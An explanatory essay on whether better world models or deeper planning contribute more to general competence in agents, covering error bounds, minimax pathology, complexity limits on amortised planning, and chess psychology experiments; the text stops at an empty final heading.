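# World models and planning depth: which matters more for general competence in agents

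## What a world model and a planner are, and what the claim says

In artificial intelligence, an agent is any system, such as a robot, a game program or a person, that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. An agent can choose better with a world model, which is whatever it has learned about its environment that lets it predict what follows from an action. It can also choose better by planning, which means comparing imagined sequences of actions before acting. The question here is which contributes more to general competence, meaning good performance across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. The claim that the world model matters more is plausible largely because people seem to perceive a great deal and search rather little, while game programs, such as those for chess, examine enormous numbers of possible sequences of moves.

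Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of a world model to 1943, before AI was a field, when the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives and settle on the best. Craik's proposal already combines a world model with planning, since the organism uses the model to try things out. In the late 1960s researchers built such models by hand, such as the one in SHRDLU, a program that answered questions about blocks on a tabletop, but the handmade models did not scale to realistic settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that "the world is its own best model". Neural networks revived the idea, because a network can learn an approximation of its environment from experience.

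### One decision, taken apart

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot approaching an obstacle it cannot see. Suppose the robot is carrying a crate to a loading bay in a warehouse, a pallet stands in the aisle ahead, and at each step the robot can go straight, turn left or turn right.

The robot's decision begins with encoding, which turns raw observations into an internal description of the current state. The encoder compresses camera images into a much smaller set of numbers, using earlier images and the robot's past movements as well as the latest frame. The history matters because a shelf now blocks the view of the pallet. If the encoder leaves the pallet out of the description, the robot may drive into it even if every later step works properly.

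The dynamics model takes that description and a possible action and predicts the next state, or a probability for each of several next states. Many systems make these predictions in a latent space, the space of compressed descriptions, and never turn them back into pictures.

A value function estimates how well things will go from a given state, usually as the total reward the agent can expect from then on. Reward is the score the task gives, such as plus one for a delivery and minus one for a collision. A position two metres from the bay has a high value even though the agent has not yet received any reward. In game programs, this component is called an evaluation function.

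The robot may also have a policy, a rule (often a neural network) that maps the state directly to an action or to probabilities over actions. It could act on the policy alone. If it searches instead, it runs the dynamics model forward along several sequences of actions, scores each one, and takes the first action of the best. For sequences of four steps the score is

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + V(z₄)

where each r is the reward predicted at that step, z₄ is the predicted state after the fourth step and V is the value function. (Most systems also shrink later terms a little, so that sooner rewards count for more.) The robot makes its first move, looks again, and typically plans afresh.

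### Why depth is expensive

With b options per step, there are bᵈ sequences of d steps. The robot has 3 options per step, so it has 9 sequences of two steps, 27 of three and 81 of four. Ten steps give 59,049 sequences and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Uncertainty increases the number further. If every action can turn out in two ways, because a person may or may not step into the aisle, four steps give 6⁴ = 1,296 branches instead of 81.

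By the same arithmetic, a thousandfold increase in computing power lets the robot look only about six steps further ahead. An agent with thirty options per move, roughly as many as a chess player has, gains about two steps.

These figures describe exhaustive search, but a program can search less. Different sequences often lead to the same situation, and the program can merge them. If the warehouse has 400 floor squares, the robot can face four ways and nothing else moves, there are only 1,600 possible situations, and 4,800 predictions cover every action in all of them. Route planners use this method, but it helps much less when there are too many possible situations to list. The program can also search selectively, using what the agent has learned. A policy that rules out one of the three options at each step cuts the number of ten-step sequences from 59,049 to 1,024, and a value function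 lets the search stop before the end of the task. Planning depth, the number of steps that the imagined sequences reach, therefore differs from the search budget, the number of imagined states or sequences that the agent examines per decision. How deeply an agent can plan on a given budget depends heavily on what it has already learned.

### Planning on the spot and planning in advance

Search at the moment of choice is a form of direct optimisation, in which the agent computes a good response to each situation from scratch. In amortised optimisation, a network instead learns from many examples how to map situations to good responses, then applies that mapping. This is called amortised planning when the network learns to give the answer a search would have found, for example by training on the output of searches.

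The word comes from accounting, and a small calculation shows why it fits. Searching all 81 four-step sequences takes 120 predictions (3 + 9 + 27 + 81, since sequences share their beginnings). Suppose engineers run this search in 100,000 practice situations and train a policy to reproduce the choices. The searches use 12 million predictions, and training takes further computation. Each later decision then takes only one pass through the policy network, so after somewhat more than 100,000 decisions the policy has saved as much computation as the searches used.

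The robot gives up flexibility. A direct optimiser can spend more computation on a harder case, and with enough time it will find the best action according to its model. If the model is accurate, this will be the best action in reality, even in a situation unlike any it has met. An amortised optimiser is only as good as its training examples and its ability to generalise from them. Even with unlimited computation, it converges on a faithful summary of its data, including the mistakes.

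Quanta Magazine describes a failure to generalise in a language model studied by researchers at Harvard and MIT. The model had learned to give nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets. According to the magazine, the model had learned a patchwork of corner-by-corner guesses, and with a consistent street map it could easily have found another way. That seems right, but finding another way on a map is itself a search, even if it takes little computation. The example favours having a map and searching it over having neither, but it doesn't show whether the missing map or the missing search mattered more.

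Most real agents mix the two kinds of optimisation, because each makes up for a weakness of the other. The policy proposes a few promising actions, the search checks them, and the value function lets the search stop before following each one to the end. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, works roughly this way. People also seem to mix them, acting from habit in familiar situations and deliberating in unfamiliar ones.

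Wang and colleagues distinguish planning with a model from learning in imagination, where the model generates made-up experience and a policy learns from it. The Dreamer family of agents learns this way. Once deployed, such a policy may never use the model again. Someone inspecting only the deployed policy would find no search and perhaps no separate world model, even though the policy learned from experience that a world model generated.

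### The claim in two strengths

The weak form of the claim is that effort spent on improving an agent's representation of its situation currently adds more to general competence than the same effort spent on deepening its search. This could be true even of agents that would be hopeless without any search, and it could stop being true in five years, once the easy improvements to representation have run out.

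According to the strong form of the claim, an agent with a good enough world model can act well without search, meaning without comparing possible futures when it chooses an action. A single important class of tasks that requires search, however good the model becomes, would refute the strong claim but not the weak one.

*A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, which she co-founded with others, ends with a bet that sounds like the strong claim. The bet, which the essay says researchers have been making for decades, is that an agent with a rich enough world model needs nothing else in order to act. But the essay counts planners, which output actions, as one of three kinds of world model, alongside renderers, which output images, and simulators, which output states. A rich enough world model may well include a planner, so the bet is compatible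 with any amount of search.

An extreme case shows how much the wording of the claim matters. An agent with a perfect value function knows, for every state, the exact total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from there. It needs to look only one step ahead. It predicts the immediate reward and next state for each option, adds that reward to the next state's value, and picks the option with the highest total. Looking further ahead cannot improve the choice, because the value already includes all later rewards. If the agent instead stores a perfect value for each action in each state, it doesn't need to predict anything.

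If the second agent has a perfect simulator but no evaluation, it can work out exactly what would follow from any sequence of actions, but it can't estimate whether being halfway down the left-hand aisle is good. It therefore needs a deep search despite its perfect model, because it has to keep simulating until the task itself delivers a reward. If the bay is twenty steps away, that could mean searching through those 3.5 billion sequences, less whatever it saves by merging.

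The perfect value of a state is, by definition, the result of choosing the best action at every step until the task ends. To produce the first agent's values, some process had to do the equivalent of an exhaustive search or find a shortcut. The first agent is therefore the limiting case of amortised planning, and it doesn't show that search is unnecessary.

### Three meanings of "a better world model"

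The phrase can refer to an improvement in any of three components.

| What improves | What changes for the warehouse robot | Part of the world model on the strict definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | It keeps track of the pallet after the shelf hides it | Yes |
| Prediction | It foresees how far the crate will slide when it brakes | Yes |
| Evaluation | It rates the long clear aisle above the short blocked one | No |

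The strict definition has considerable support in recent papers. Wang and colleagues define a world model by its function, mapping a state and an action to possible consequences, and they exclude a value estimate that lacks such a mapping. *World Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes a learned function that approximates how the environment changes. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw the same line in *Agentic World Modeling*, but for a different reason. They argue that a world model is descriptive and a planner is normative, because a planner chooses among predicted futures according to an objective. They assign encoding and dynamics to the model, and place the policy, the reward and the value function on the planner's side.

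The definition of "world model" matters for nearly all the evidence. Under the strict definition, the first extreme agent, which stores action values, has no world model and the second has a perfect one, so the pair counts against the claim. An experiment in which better evaluation beats deeper search supports the claim only under a broad definition, which includes everything the agent has learned about its environment.

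One case for the broad definition comes from *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), which argues that a value function cannot be effective unless it contains an implicit world model. The researchers trained an agent to play a survival game called Crafter using proximal policy optimisation, a standard method that involves no explicit model. They changed one thing in an observed state, held everything else fixed, and recorded how the value estimate changed. The paper concludes that the value function does form a world model after long training. The method can directly show that the estimate responds to particular features of the state, which is evidence about encoding and evaluation. It isn't yet evidence of a dynamics model, because a change in the value estimate does not specify the next state, and a planner could not use the estimate to obtain one.

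MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns the dynamics it searches with, is a harder case for the strict camp. Its training pushes the dynamics model to support good predictions of reward, value and policy, but not to reproduce what the agent observes. Wang and colleagues count this model as a world model because the search uses it repeatedly to work out the consequences of actions. But prediction and evaluation improve together in such a system, so experimenters will have trouble attributing a gain to one or the other.

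A world model can also be good at encoding or prediction without being good at both. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) separates work that treats a world model as a way to understand the present situation from work that treats it as a way to simulate what happens next. A video generator can produce realistic futures but be unreliable for control because it no longer represents something hidden from view. The team thinks understanding should come first and prediction should serve it, though it also calls predictive rollout indispensable. This view is close to the weak claim, if "better" means better encoding.

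A lower average prediction error also doesn't necessarily help an agent. Wang and colleagues, who focus on safety, call an error decision-critical if it changes something like the ranking of the safest plans or the action selected. A blurred prediction of the shelf labels doesn't affect what the robot does, but predicting a pallet half a metre too far to the left may lead it to choose a different action.

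### What a fair test has to hold fixed

Because the model and the planner have separate roles, their contributions can be tested separately. Chu and colleagues point out that researchers can put different planners on top of the same dynamics model, or swap different dynamics models into the same planner. Ideally they would do both. Each swap is a kind of ablation, an experiment that removes or weakens one component to measure its contribution. Suppose a robot with a poor model and shallow search completes 40% of its deliveries. A better model alone raises this to 60%, deeper search alone to 55%, and the two together to 90%. The better model alone adds five points more than deeper search alone. But deeper search adds 15 points with the poor model and 30 with the better one, so 15 of the 50 points gained from making both improvements depend on combining them.

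Agents have to be compared using equal amounts of computation. A larger network may encode the scene better but take ten times as long to process each imagined state. Under the same time limit, the robot then examines a tenth as many states. With three options per step, this makes an exhaustive search about two steps shallower. A study that ignores computation time will therefore be biased toward the larger network. If it counts only the computation used at the moment of choice, it will be biased toward any agent that did its planning during training.

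The training data should also be the same. If one policy learned from the robot's own trial and error and another from the output of a deep search, the second contains the results of planning, even if it now acts quickly. Its advantage is therefore not evidence that planning was unnecessary.

Both agents have to face the same task, but the choice of task can decide the result. In an open hall with the loading bay in plain view, a robot needs only one step of lookahead and a rough sense of distance, and only better perception could improve its performance. In a maze of one-way aisles, where the effect of an early wrong turn appears only fifteen steps later, even a robot with excellent perception needs to search ahead if its value function is crude. Testing a claim about general competence therefore requires a range of tasks, and the range must be the same for every agent.

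## What error bounds say about looking further ahead

Real agents fall between the two extremes just described, a perfect value function and none at all. Their value functions are roughly right, and they can search some way ahead. Reinforcement learning, the field that studies agents learning from reward, has a formula that relates the two. It assumes that the agent has an exact dynamics model and that its search always finds the highest-scoring sequence. An agent that searches H steps ahead then loses at most

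2 · γᴴ · ε / (1 − γ)

The loss is the total reward the best possible behaviour would earn minus the total the agent earns. H is the planning depth. ε (epsilon) is the value function's largest error in any state, whether too high or too low. γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less later rewards count, so a reward of 1 that arrives t steps from now counts as γᵗ.

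The formula follows from a short argument. Suppose the warehouse robot must choose between a good sequence and a bad one. At worst, its value function underestimates the good sequence's end state by ε and overestimates the bad one's by ε. Both errors lie H steps away, so each is discounted to γᴴε, and a wrong choice loses at most 2γᴴε. If the robot makes such a mistake at every step forever, the discounted losses add up to at most 2γᴴε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γᴴε/(1 − γ).

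Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020) state the error bound for one-step lookahead in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* and credit it to Singh and Yee. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) show in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that searches H steps acts exactly like one that looks one step ahead with a better value function, the one it would get by searching H − 1 steps from every state. Each of those H − 1 steps multiplies the largest error in the value function by at most the discount factor γ.

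With γ = 0.95, the bound comes out as follows.

| Planning depth H | Bound if ε = 1 | Bound if ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 19 |
| 10 | 24 | 12 |
| 20 | 14.3 | 7.2 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

Halving ε lowers the bound as much as searching 13 to 14 steps further. For a robot with three options per step, searching exhaustively for 13 more steps multiplies the number of sequences by 1.6 million, and 14 more steps multiplies it by 4.8 million. If the robot can merge sequences that lead to the same situation, as in the warehouse with 1,600 possible situations, searching 14 more steps takes about 67,000 more predictions. A better value function therefore saves much more computation when there are too many situations to list than when the robot can list them all.

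This bound limits the worst-case loss and does not forecast performance. If the value function overrates every state by exactly 1, then ε is 1 and the one-step bound is 38, but the agent loses nothing, because adding the same amount to every option leaves their ranking unchanged. The bound can also exceed the total reward available. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the total cannot exceed 20 at this discount, so a limit of 38 on the loss is uninformative. Halving ε tightens the bound as much as looking between six and seven steps further ahead when γ = 0.9, and about 69 steps further when γ = 0.99.

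The comparison is also between evaluation and search depth, and it assumes perfect prediction. Under the strict definition, which leaves the value function out of the world model, the comparison has no bearing on whether a better world model helps more than deeper search. The formula leaves out encoding because it assumes the agent knows which state it is in.

### When the dynamics model is wrong

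Let m be the largest error in the probability that the dynamics model gives to any outcome of a single step. Errors accumulate, because the second prediction starts from the result of the first. After t steps the predicted probabilities can be wrong by as much as t·m. If R is the largest reward per step and V the highest value the value function ever gives, with neither ever negative, the bound becomes

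2/(1 − γ) · [ m·R·(γ + 2γ² + … + (H − 1)γᴴ⁻¹) + m·V·H·γᴴ + γᴴ·ε ]

The first term covers rewards the agent expects along the way but may not get. The second covers the chance that it evaluates the wrong final state, and the third is the same value error as before. This version suits an agent that replans at every step. Sikchi and colleagues prove a similar bound, with the divisor 1 − γᴴ, for an agent that carries out all H steps before replanning. They also add a term for searches that miss the best action sequence.

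Greater depth shrinks the third term but gives prediction errors more steps in which to accumulate. With γ = 0.95, ε = 1, R = 1 and V = 5, the depth with the lowest bound depends heavily on m:

| Dynamics error per step (m) | Best depth | Bound at that depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 61 | 14.7 |
| 0.25% | 21 | 28.0 |
| 0.5% | 7 or 8 | 36.2 |
| 1% | 1 | 39.9 |

The best depth isn't always an intermediate one. If value estimates can run as high as 20, the most this discount allows, the first two terms combine so that the bound is lowest at unlimited depth when the error is below about 0.26% per step, and at one step when it is above that. Errors accumulate even faster without discounting. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* considers tasks that end after H steps, where the error in the predicted total can reach H(H − 1)/2 times the one-step error, or 45 times at ten steps and 190 times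 at twenty.

These formulas suggest that a better world model can make deeper search less useful or more useful, depending on which part of the model improves. Better evaluation is a substitute for depth, so searching further helps less. In the first table, going from one step to ten lowers the bound by 14 when ε is 1 but by only 7 when ε is 0.5. Better prediction makes depth more useful, because an agent with an accurate dynamics model can search further before its errors outweigh the gain. An experimenter who improves the dynamics model but keeps the old planning depth may therefore underestimate the improvement's value.

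### Short horizons as protection against overfitting

A second reason to plan over a short horizon concerns how agents get their models. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied agents that estimate a model from limited data and then compute the best policy for that model. They shortened the agents' horizon by planning with a lower discount factor than the one used to score performance. A discount factor of γ corresponds to a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.99 means about 100 steps and 0.9 about ten.

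Their explanation is overfitting, in which a learner with too many possible answers picks one that fits the noise in its data. If a task's rewards are fixed but its transitions could be anything, the set of policies that could be optimal depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0, there is normally only one, which takes the largest immediate reward in each state. The set never shrinks as the discount factor rises. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and with a long enough horizon at least 256 of them could be optimal. A planner with a long horizon therefore chooses from a much larger set using the same data.

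Jiang and colleagues turn this into a bound with two parts. The first is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, which vanishes as the planning discount γ approaches the task's own. The second is the loss from planning with an estimated model, which grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − γ)² and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the second part by at least 100, so the agent would need at least 10,000 times as much data to offset the increase. Few real losses are as large as the bound allows, but it is clear enough that an agent with less data will have a less accurate model and should therefore plan over a shorter horizon.

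The researchers checked this on 1,000 randomly generated tasks, each with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. They gave the agent between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten random actions and computed the resulting policy exactly, so computing time didn't affect the results. The best planning discount was on average well below 0.99, and it rose with the amount of data. But random tasks like these probably favor short horizons. Each action can lead to as many as five of the ten states, so the effects of a choice soon fade, whereas they would last longer in a warehouse with one-way aisles. A follow-up, *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looks at accurate models and identifies features of the rewards and transitions that limit how much a shallow planner can lose.

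In another test, the model was accurate but the search was limited. The agent played RockSample, a standard planning problem with too many situations to list, and chose its actions with UCT, which samples imagined sequences of actions and focuses on the promising ones. The researchers gave it 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 sequences per decision and varied their maximum length, or depth. An intermediate depth earned the most reward for each number of sequences, and the best depth increased with that number. So even with an accurate model, searching deeper helps only if the number of sequences also grows.

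### When search misses the good sequence

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) isolates this problem with a simple example. An agent starts at one end of a chain of states. In every state, one action moves it forward and all the others send it to a dead end it can never leave. The agent gets a reward only at the far end of the chain. It has a perfect dynamics model and a perfect value function. To plan, it draws action sequences uniformly at random, simulates each one, and picks the sequence with the highest value.

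With A actions and sequences of n steps, only one sequence in Aⁿ avoids the dead end. The chance that at least one of k random sequences is the right one is

1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵏ

For 10 actions and 1,000 sequences, the chance is about 0.63 at three steps, below 0.1 at four, and about one in ten million at ten. To reach 0.63 at ten steps, the agent would need ten billion sequences.

The earlier bounds don't show this failure because they assume that the search finds the best sequence. On a fixed budget that assumption gets less plausible with every added step. But the example counts against random search more than against search as such. As Chang and colleagues point out, the agent could avoid the failure by acting on its value function. It would try each of the ten actions once in its model and take the only one that leads to a state of non-zero value. A rough policy would help too. If a policy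 proposes the right action half the time, instead of one time in ten, 1,000 ten-step sequences include the good one with a probability of about 0.62. Learned knowledge makes the deep search possible, and the knowledge that does so here is in the policy or the value function. The dynamics model was perfect from the start and didn't help. (In the same paper's experiments, adding search to a trained agent with an accurate model made it worse, for a further reason that concerns how value functions learn.)

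### Games in which deeper search plays worse

The first formula gives no bound for chess. A win counts the same however long it takes, so γ is 1, the formula divides by zero, and errors in distant evaluations are not discounted. Game programs traditionally use minimax search, which assumes that each side picks its best move. The program evaluates the positions where the search stops, then works backwards, taking the highest value on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's.

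In the early 1980s Dana Nau and Don Beal independently discovered that deeper minimax search leads to worse decisions in infinitely many games. Judea Pearl designed one that shows the effect. Each square of the board is randomly marked as a win or a loss. The players take turns discarding half of the board, and the mark on the last square decides the game. Nau proved that in a large family of idealised game trees, searching deeper without reaching the end of the game pushes the chance of a correct decision towards that of a random choice.

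A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that every position offers two moves, that a won position has exactly one winning move, and that the evaluation function misjudges each position with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. In a lost position, both moves hand the opponent a win. A program that searches one move ahead misjudges a lost position if it misjudges either of the resulting positions, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 19%. It misjudges a won position if it mistakes the winning move for a losing one and judges the losing move correctly, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. Deeper search uses more evaluations, but the way it combines them compounds their errors. Repeating the calculation gives error rates of about 17% after two levels of search, 27% after four and between 35% and 38% after six.

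If we change one assumption, so that both moves win in every won position, the program overlooks a win only when it misjudges both moves. The same 10% error rate then falls below 4% after two levels and below 1% after four. The two cases are opposite extremes, and ordinary games seem to be much closer to the second. A chess player who is a rook ahead usually has many winning moves, and most of the positions that follow are also winning.

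Researchers use "similarity" to mean the tendency of neighbouring positions to have similar values. *Pathology in Minimax Searching* (2007) varied similarity together with the number of moves per position and the granularity of the evaluation, meaning how many different scores it can give. Deeper search did harm more often when there were more moves per position, and less often when similarity was greater or granularity was finer. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) reached a compatible result using a model with real-valued scores and suitably modelled errors, which removed the harm altogether. Zuckerman et al. report that in practice, programs that searched deeper almost always played better in all popular games.

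The effect also occurs outside contrived board games. *Thinking Too Much* studies it in route-finding without an opponent, on maps from commercial computer games. Researchers have also constructed games in which UCT shows the effect. Whether depth helps depends on how the evaluation function's errors are distributed, and an agent facing an unfamiliar task can't assume that the distribution is as favorable as it is in chess.

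### Lookahead as a correction

So far the theory has mostly given reasons for caution about depth, but the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas draws a far more favourable conclusion from much the same mathematics. His *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates off-line training, which produces a value function, from on-line play, in which the agent searches when it has to choose an action. He argues that the on-line step mostly determines how well the agent performs and that training is secondary.

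Bertsekas's argument rests on Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations. To find where a curve meets a line, one starts with a guess, replaces the curve with its tangent at the guess, and takes the point where the tangent meets the line as the next guess. Close to the solution, each round roughly squares the error, so an error of 0.1 becomes about 0.01 and then about 0.0001. The perfect value function is the solution of such an equation. Bertsekas shows that if an agent looks one step ahead using an approximate value function, the true value of its behaviour equals the result of one Newton step from that approximation. The agent can therefore perform much better than the accuracy of its value function would suggest.

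He illustrates this with a one-dimensional control problem. A cart stands at a distance x from its target. At each step, a controller pushes it by an amount u, which moves it to x + u and incurs a cost of x² + u². The lowest possible total cost is about 1.618x². Suppose the controller uses an estimate of 3x², which is 85% too high. If it looks one step ahead, its actual total cost is 1.667x², only 3% above the lowest possible. If it instead estimates all future costs as zero and looks one step ahead, it never pushes, because pushing adds an immediate cost and appears to save nothing, and its total cost grows without limit. With the same zero estimate, two steps of lookahead give a total cost of 1.667x², and three give 1.619x².

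Bertsekas adds that for finite problems with discounting, a long enough search finds an optimal policy however bad the value function is. The first formula implies the same result, because as H grows, 2γᴴε eventually falls below the gap between the best action and the next best, and beyond that depth the agent always chooses the best action.

The argument matters most for general competence when the task changes. Suppose the floor under the cart tilts, so that each step now takes it from x to 2x + u. The previously optimal policy now pushes too weakly, and the cart runs away. A controller that keeps its old value function but has the new dynamics model does much better. Its cost is 43% above the new optimum with one step of lookahead and 0.7% above with two, so two steps of search almost completely make up for the outdated training. But if the controller also keeps its old dynamics model,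 searching to any depth reproduces the old policy, and the cart still runs away. Bertsekas also requires the agent to keep its model current by re-estimating how the system behaves as it goes along.

Because of that condition, the argument shows only that search can make up for poor evaluation when prediction is good, so it is limited as evidence against the importance of the world model. It also supports a little lookahead more strongly than a lot. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that in a search of many steps, only the final improvement, the choice of an action, is a Newton step. The other steps are ordinary contractions, each of which shrinks the error by the factor γ. They can still be indispensable because they bring a poor estimate close enough for the Newton step to work, as the second step did for the controller that expected no future costs. Bertsekas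 also cites the success of long lookahead in programs such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught player of chess and Go, but that evidence is empirical and doesn't follow from the error bounds.

### Problems with no compact shortcut

Amortised planning could in principle replace almost all search, if a network learned the perfect value function. But complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, gives reason to doubt that a network of manageable size can always represent that function.

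In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in chess, generalised to boards of any size, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. So no procedure whose running time grows only polynomially (as a fixed power of the board's size) can play it perfectly, including any that evaluates positions quickly without looking ahead.

That theorem concerns a single procedure for all board sizes, so it leaves open whether amortised planning could work with a separate network for each size, trained for as long as engineers liked. A result that Richard Karp and Richard Lipton published in 1980 gives reason to doubt that networks of modest size would be enough. Suppose the warehouse robot has to visit n shelves by the shortest route, a version of the travelling salesman problem, and that for every n some modest network always names the best next shelf. The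 robot could find the shortest route by consulting the network n times. The travelling salesman problem is as hard as any in the large class called NP, so modest networks could then solve every problem in that class. Karp and Lipton showed that this would collapse a hierarchy of problems, which theorists believe get harder at each level, down to its second level. Their argument applies however the networks were found, so unlimited training doesn't get round it. Most complexity theorists expect no such collapse, though nobody has proved it.

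If they are right, the strong form of the claim fails for perfect performance on tasks like these, because no compact policy can replace the computation. These results don't rule out the weak form, because they concern the hardest cases of problems that grow without limit, and a network may still give very good answers on nearly all the cases an agent meets. Ordinary chess has a board of fixed size, so the theorem about growing boards doesn't limit how well a network could play it. A searching agent can spend more time on the hard cases, but they remain hard, because every known method of solving them exactly also takes exponential time in the worst case.

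## Experiments on how far people look ahead

People are the standard example of agents that act well without searching much. The error bounds can't test this, because they start from a given planning depth and a given error in the value function, and nobody can read either from a person's head. Psychologists have to infer them from what people say, remember and choose, and they have mostly used board games to do it. A board game fixes one component for everybody. Anyone who knows the rules has an exact dynamics model, at least for a single move, so differences in skill must come mainly from encoding, evaluation, policy or search. (Keeping an imagined position clear in mind after several moves is harder.)

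### What chess players say and what they remember

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot gave chess players a position and had them think aloud while they chose a move. According to Fernand Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, de Groot found that the best players in the world did not consider many more moves than weaker experts, but identified good moves much sooner. By de Groot's account, the world champion Max Euwe understood more about a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

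Chess masters do search, and every protocol from de Groot's standard experiment contains evidence of it (Gobet, 2018). Thinking aloud gives a fairly direct record of search, but only of the part that players put into words. If a master dismisses 28 of 30 legal moves without noticing them, the recording will show a search of two moves but not the knowledge that ruled out the rest. De Groot also compared strong players with stronger ones, so his result is weak evidence about beginners. Later estimates of depth vary widely. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which top players looked 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average and 6.8 to 9.1 at most, and another in which grandmasters averaged 13.8.

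De Groot also tested perception by briefly showing players a position and asking them to rebuild it from memory. Stronger players placed more pieces correctly. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon added boards with scrambled pieces as a control. Players rebuilt real positions better than scrambled ones, as Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues recount in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (2026). The experts' advantage nearly vanished on scrambled boards, so it can't have come from better general memory. Later researchers found that a small advantage remains, which the Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* attributes to bits of familiar structure that occur by chance.

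Chase and Simon concluded that players store small groups of pieces, called chunks, and see a position as a few chunks where a beginner sees two dozen separate pieces. Gobet and Simon later extended this into template theory, in which some chunks grow into templates, larger structures with slots that the player can quickly fill with details of the current position.

In these theories a chunk encodes the position in compressed form. It also comes with typical moves, which makes it part of a policy, and with a judgement of who stands better, which makes it part of a value function. On the strict definition, most of what makes a chunk useful for choosing a move therefore lies outside the world model, so the psychologists' debate over "pattern recognition or search" is not quite a debate about world models and planning.

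The recall experiments measure only how players encode positions. They show that experts do this more efficiently, but years of play could improve both memory for positions and choice of moves without the first causing the second. The psychologist Dennis Holding raised a similar objection, arguing that chess skill rests on search, general knowledge and evaluation. In *Pattern recognition makes search possible* (1998), Gobet and Simon concede that the original theory underestimated the size of chunks. But they maintain that Holding misread the theory, because players recognise patterns in the positions they imagine as well as in the one on the board.

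Gobet built this idea into a computer model called SEARCH, described in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997). When the model has 150,000 chunks, a number meant to approximate a grandmaster, 62% of the moves it searches come from templates, 23% from chunks and 15% from general rules of thumb. Knowledge lets a player look further ahead because good moves come to mind automatically, but it also lets the player stop sooner because they can evaluate a position confidently. On balance, stronger players search deeper in Gobet's simulations. If he is right, experts search deeper partly because of what they recognise, and an experimenter who measures only depth will attribute some of the benefit of knowledge to search.

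### Chess with less time

Researchers can limit a chess player's time more easily than the player's knowledge. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), Bruce Burns used tournament records to study blitz chess, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, or about 7.5 seconds per move, and so has much less opportunity to search. Burns reasoned that if fast processes such as recognition account for much of the variation in skill, players who are better at normal chess should also be better at blitz. They were, and innovations-report's *Chess masters are quick on the trigger* describes normal chess ratings as accurate predictors of blitz results.

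A high correlation between results in blitz and slower chess is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ranking would stay the same if every player became much worse at blitz by the same amount. Players who calculate well may also calculate quickly, and would then keep their lead at any speed. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) reports that calculation in speed chess gets more accurate with expertise.

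Other studies measured how much the quality of play falls when players have less time. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Gobet and Simon examined matches in which Garry Kasparov had little time per move because he was playing four to eight strong opponents at once. They measured his playing strength in Elo, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%. His rating in these matches was only slightly lower than under tournament conditions. Across these and four more matches, his median performance was 2,682, above the 2,500 required for the grandmaster title.

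Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) thought this understated the importance of search. They had a chess program look for blunders in games between top grandmasters, counting any move that was worse than the program's choice by about a pawn and a half or more. The same players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, at about three minutes per move, and 6.85 in rapid games, at under thirty seconds per move. Chabris and Hearst called the decline in quality substantial. Gobet replied that a 36.5% rise in blunders is small for a more than sixfold cut in thinking time, and that if search were the key factor, examining a sixth as many positions should have hurt their play more.

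Gobet's reply overlooks how slowly search depth grows with time. If time were cut sixfold, a player who searched all thirty options at each move would lose only about half a move of depth, and one who considered just three would lose only 1.6 moves. A player who relied entirely on search might therefore also blunder only somewhat more often. The fairest conclusion seems to be Gobet's own, that the size of the effect is impossible to interpret without a quantitative prediction or the blunder rates of weaker players.

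Chabris and Hearst also counted blunders in blindfold games, which the grandmasters played at about the rapid pace without seeing the board. The players made 7.63 blunders per 1,000 moves, and the difference from ordinary rapid play was not statistically reliable. Apparently a grandmaster who has an internal description of the position gains little from seeing the board, though Gobet warns that the players may have chosen safer moves when they couldn't see it.

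Time pressure reduces how much a player can search without changing what the player knows, so these studies can show what search adds for a given person but not what knowledge adds. Their results don't all favor recognition over search. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe experiments in which players chose moves under time pressure or while counting backwards, conditions that are supposed to disrupt search but spare recognition. Both hurt experts' play more than novices', as one would expect if experts normally search more.

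### Fitting a search model to people's moves

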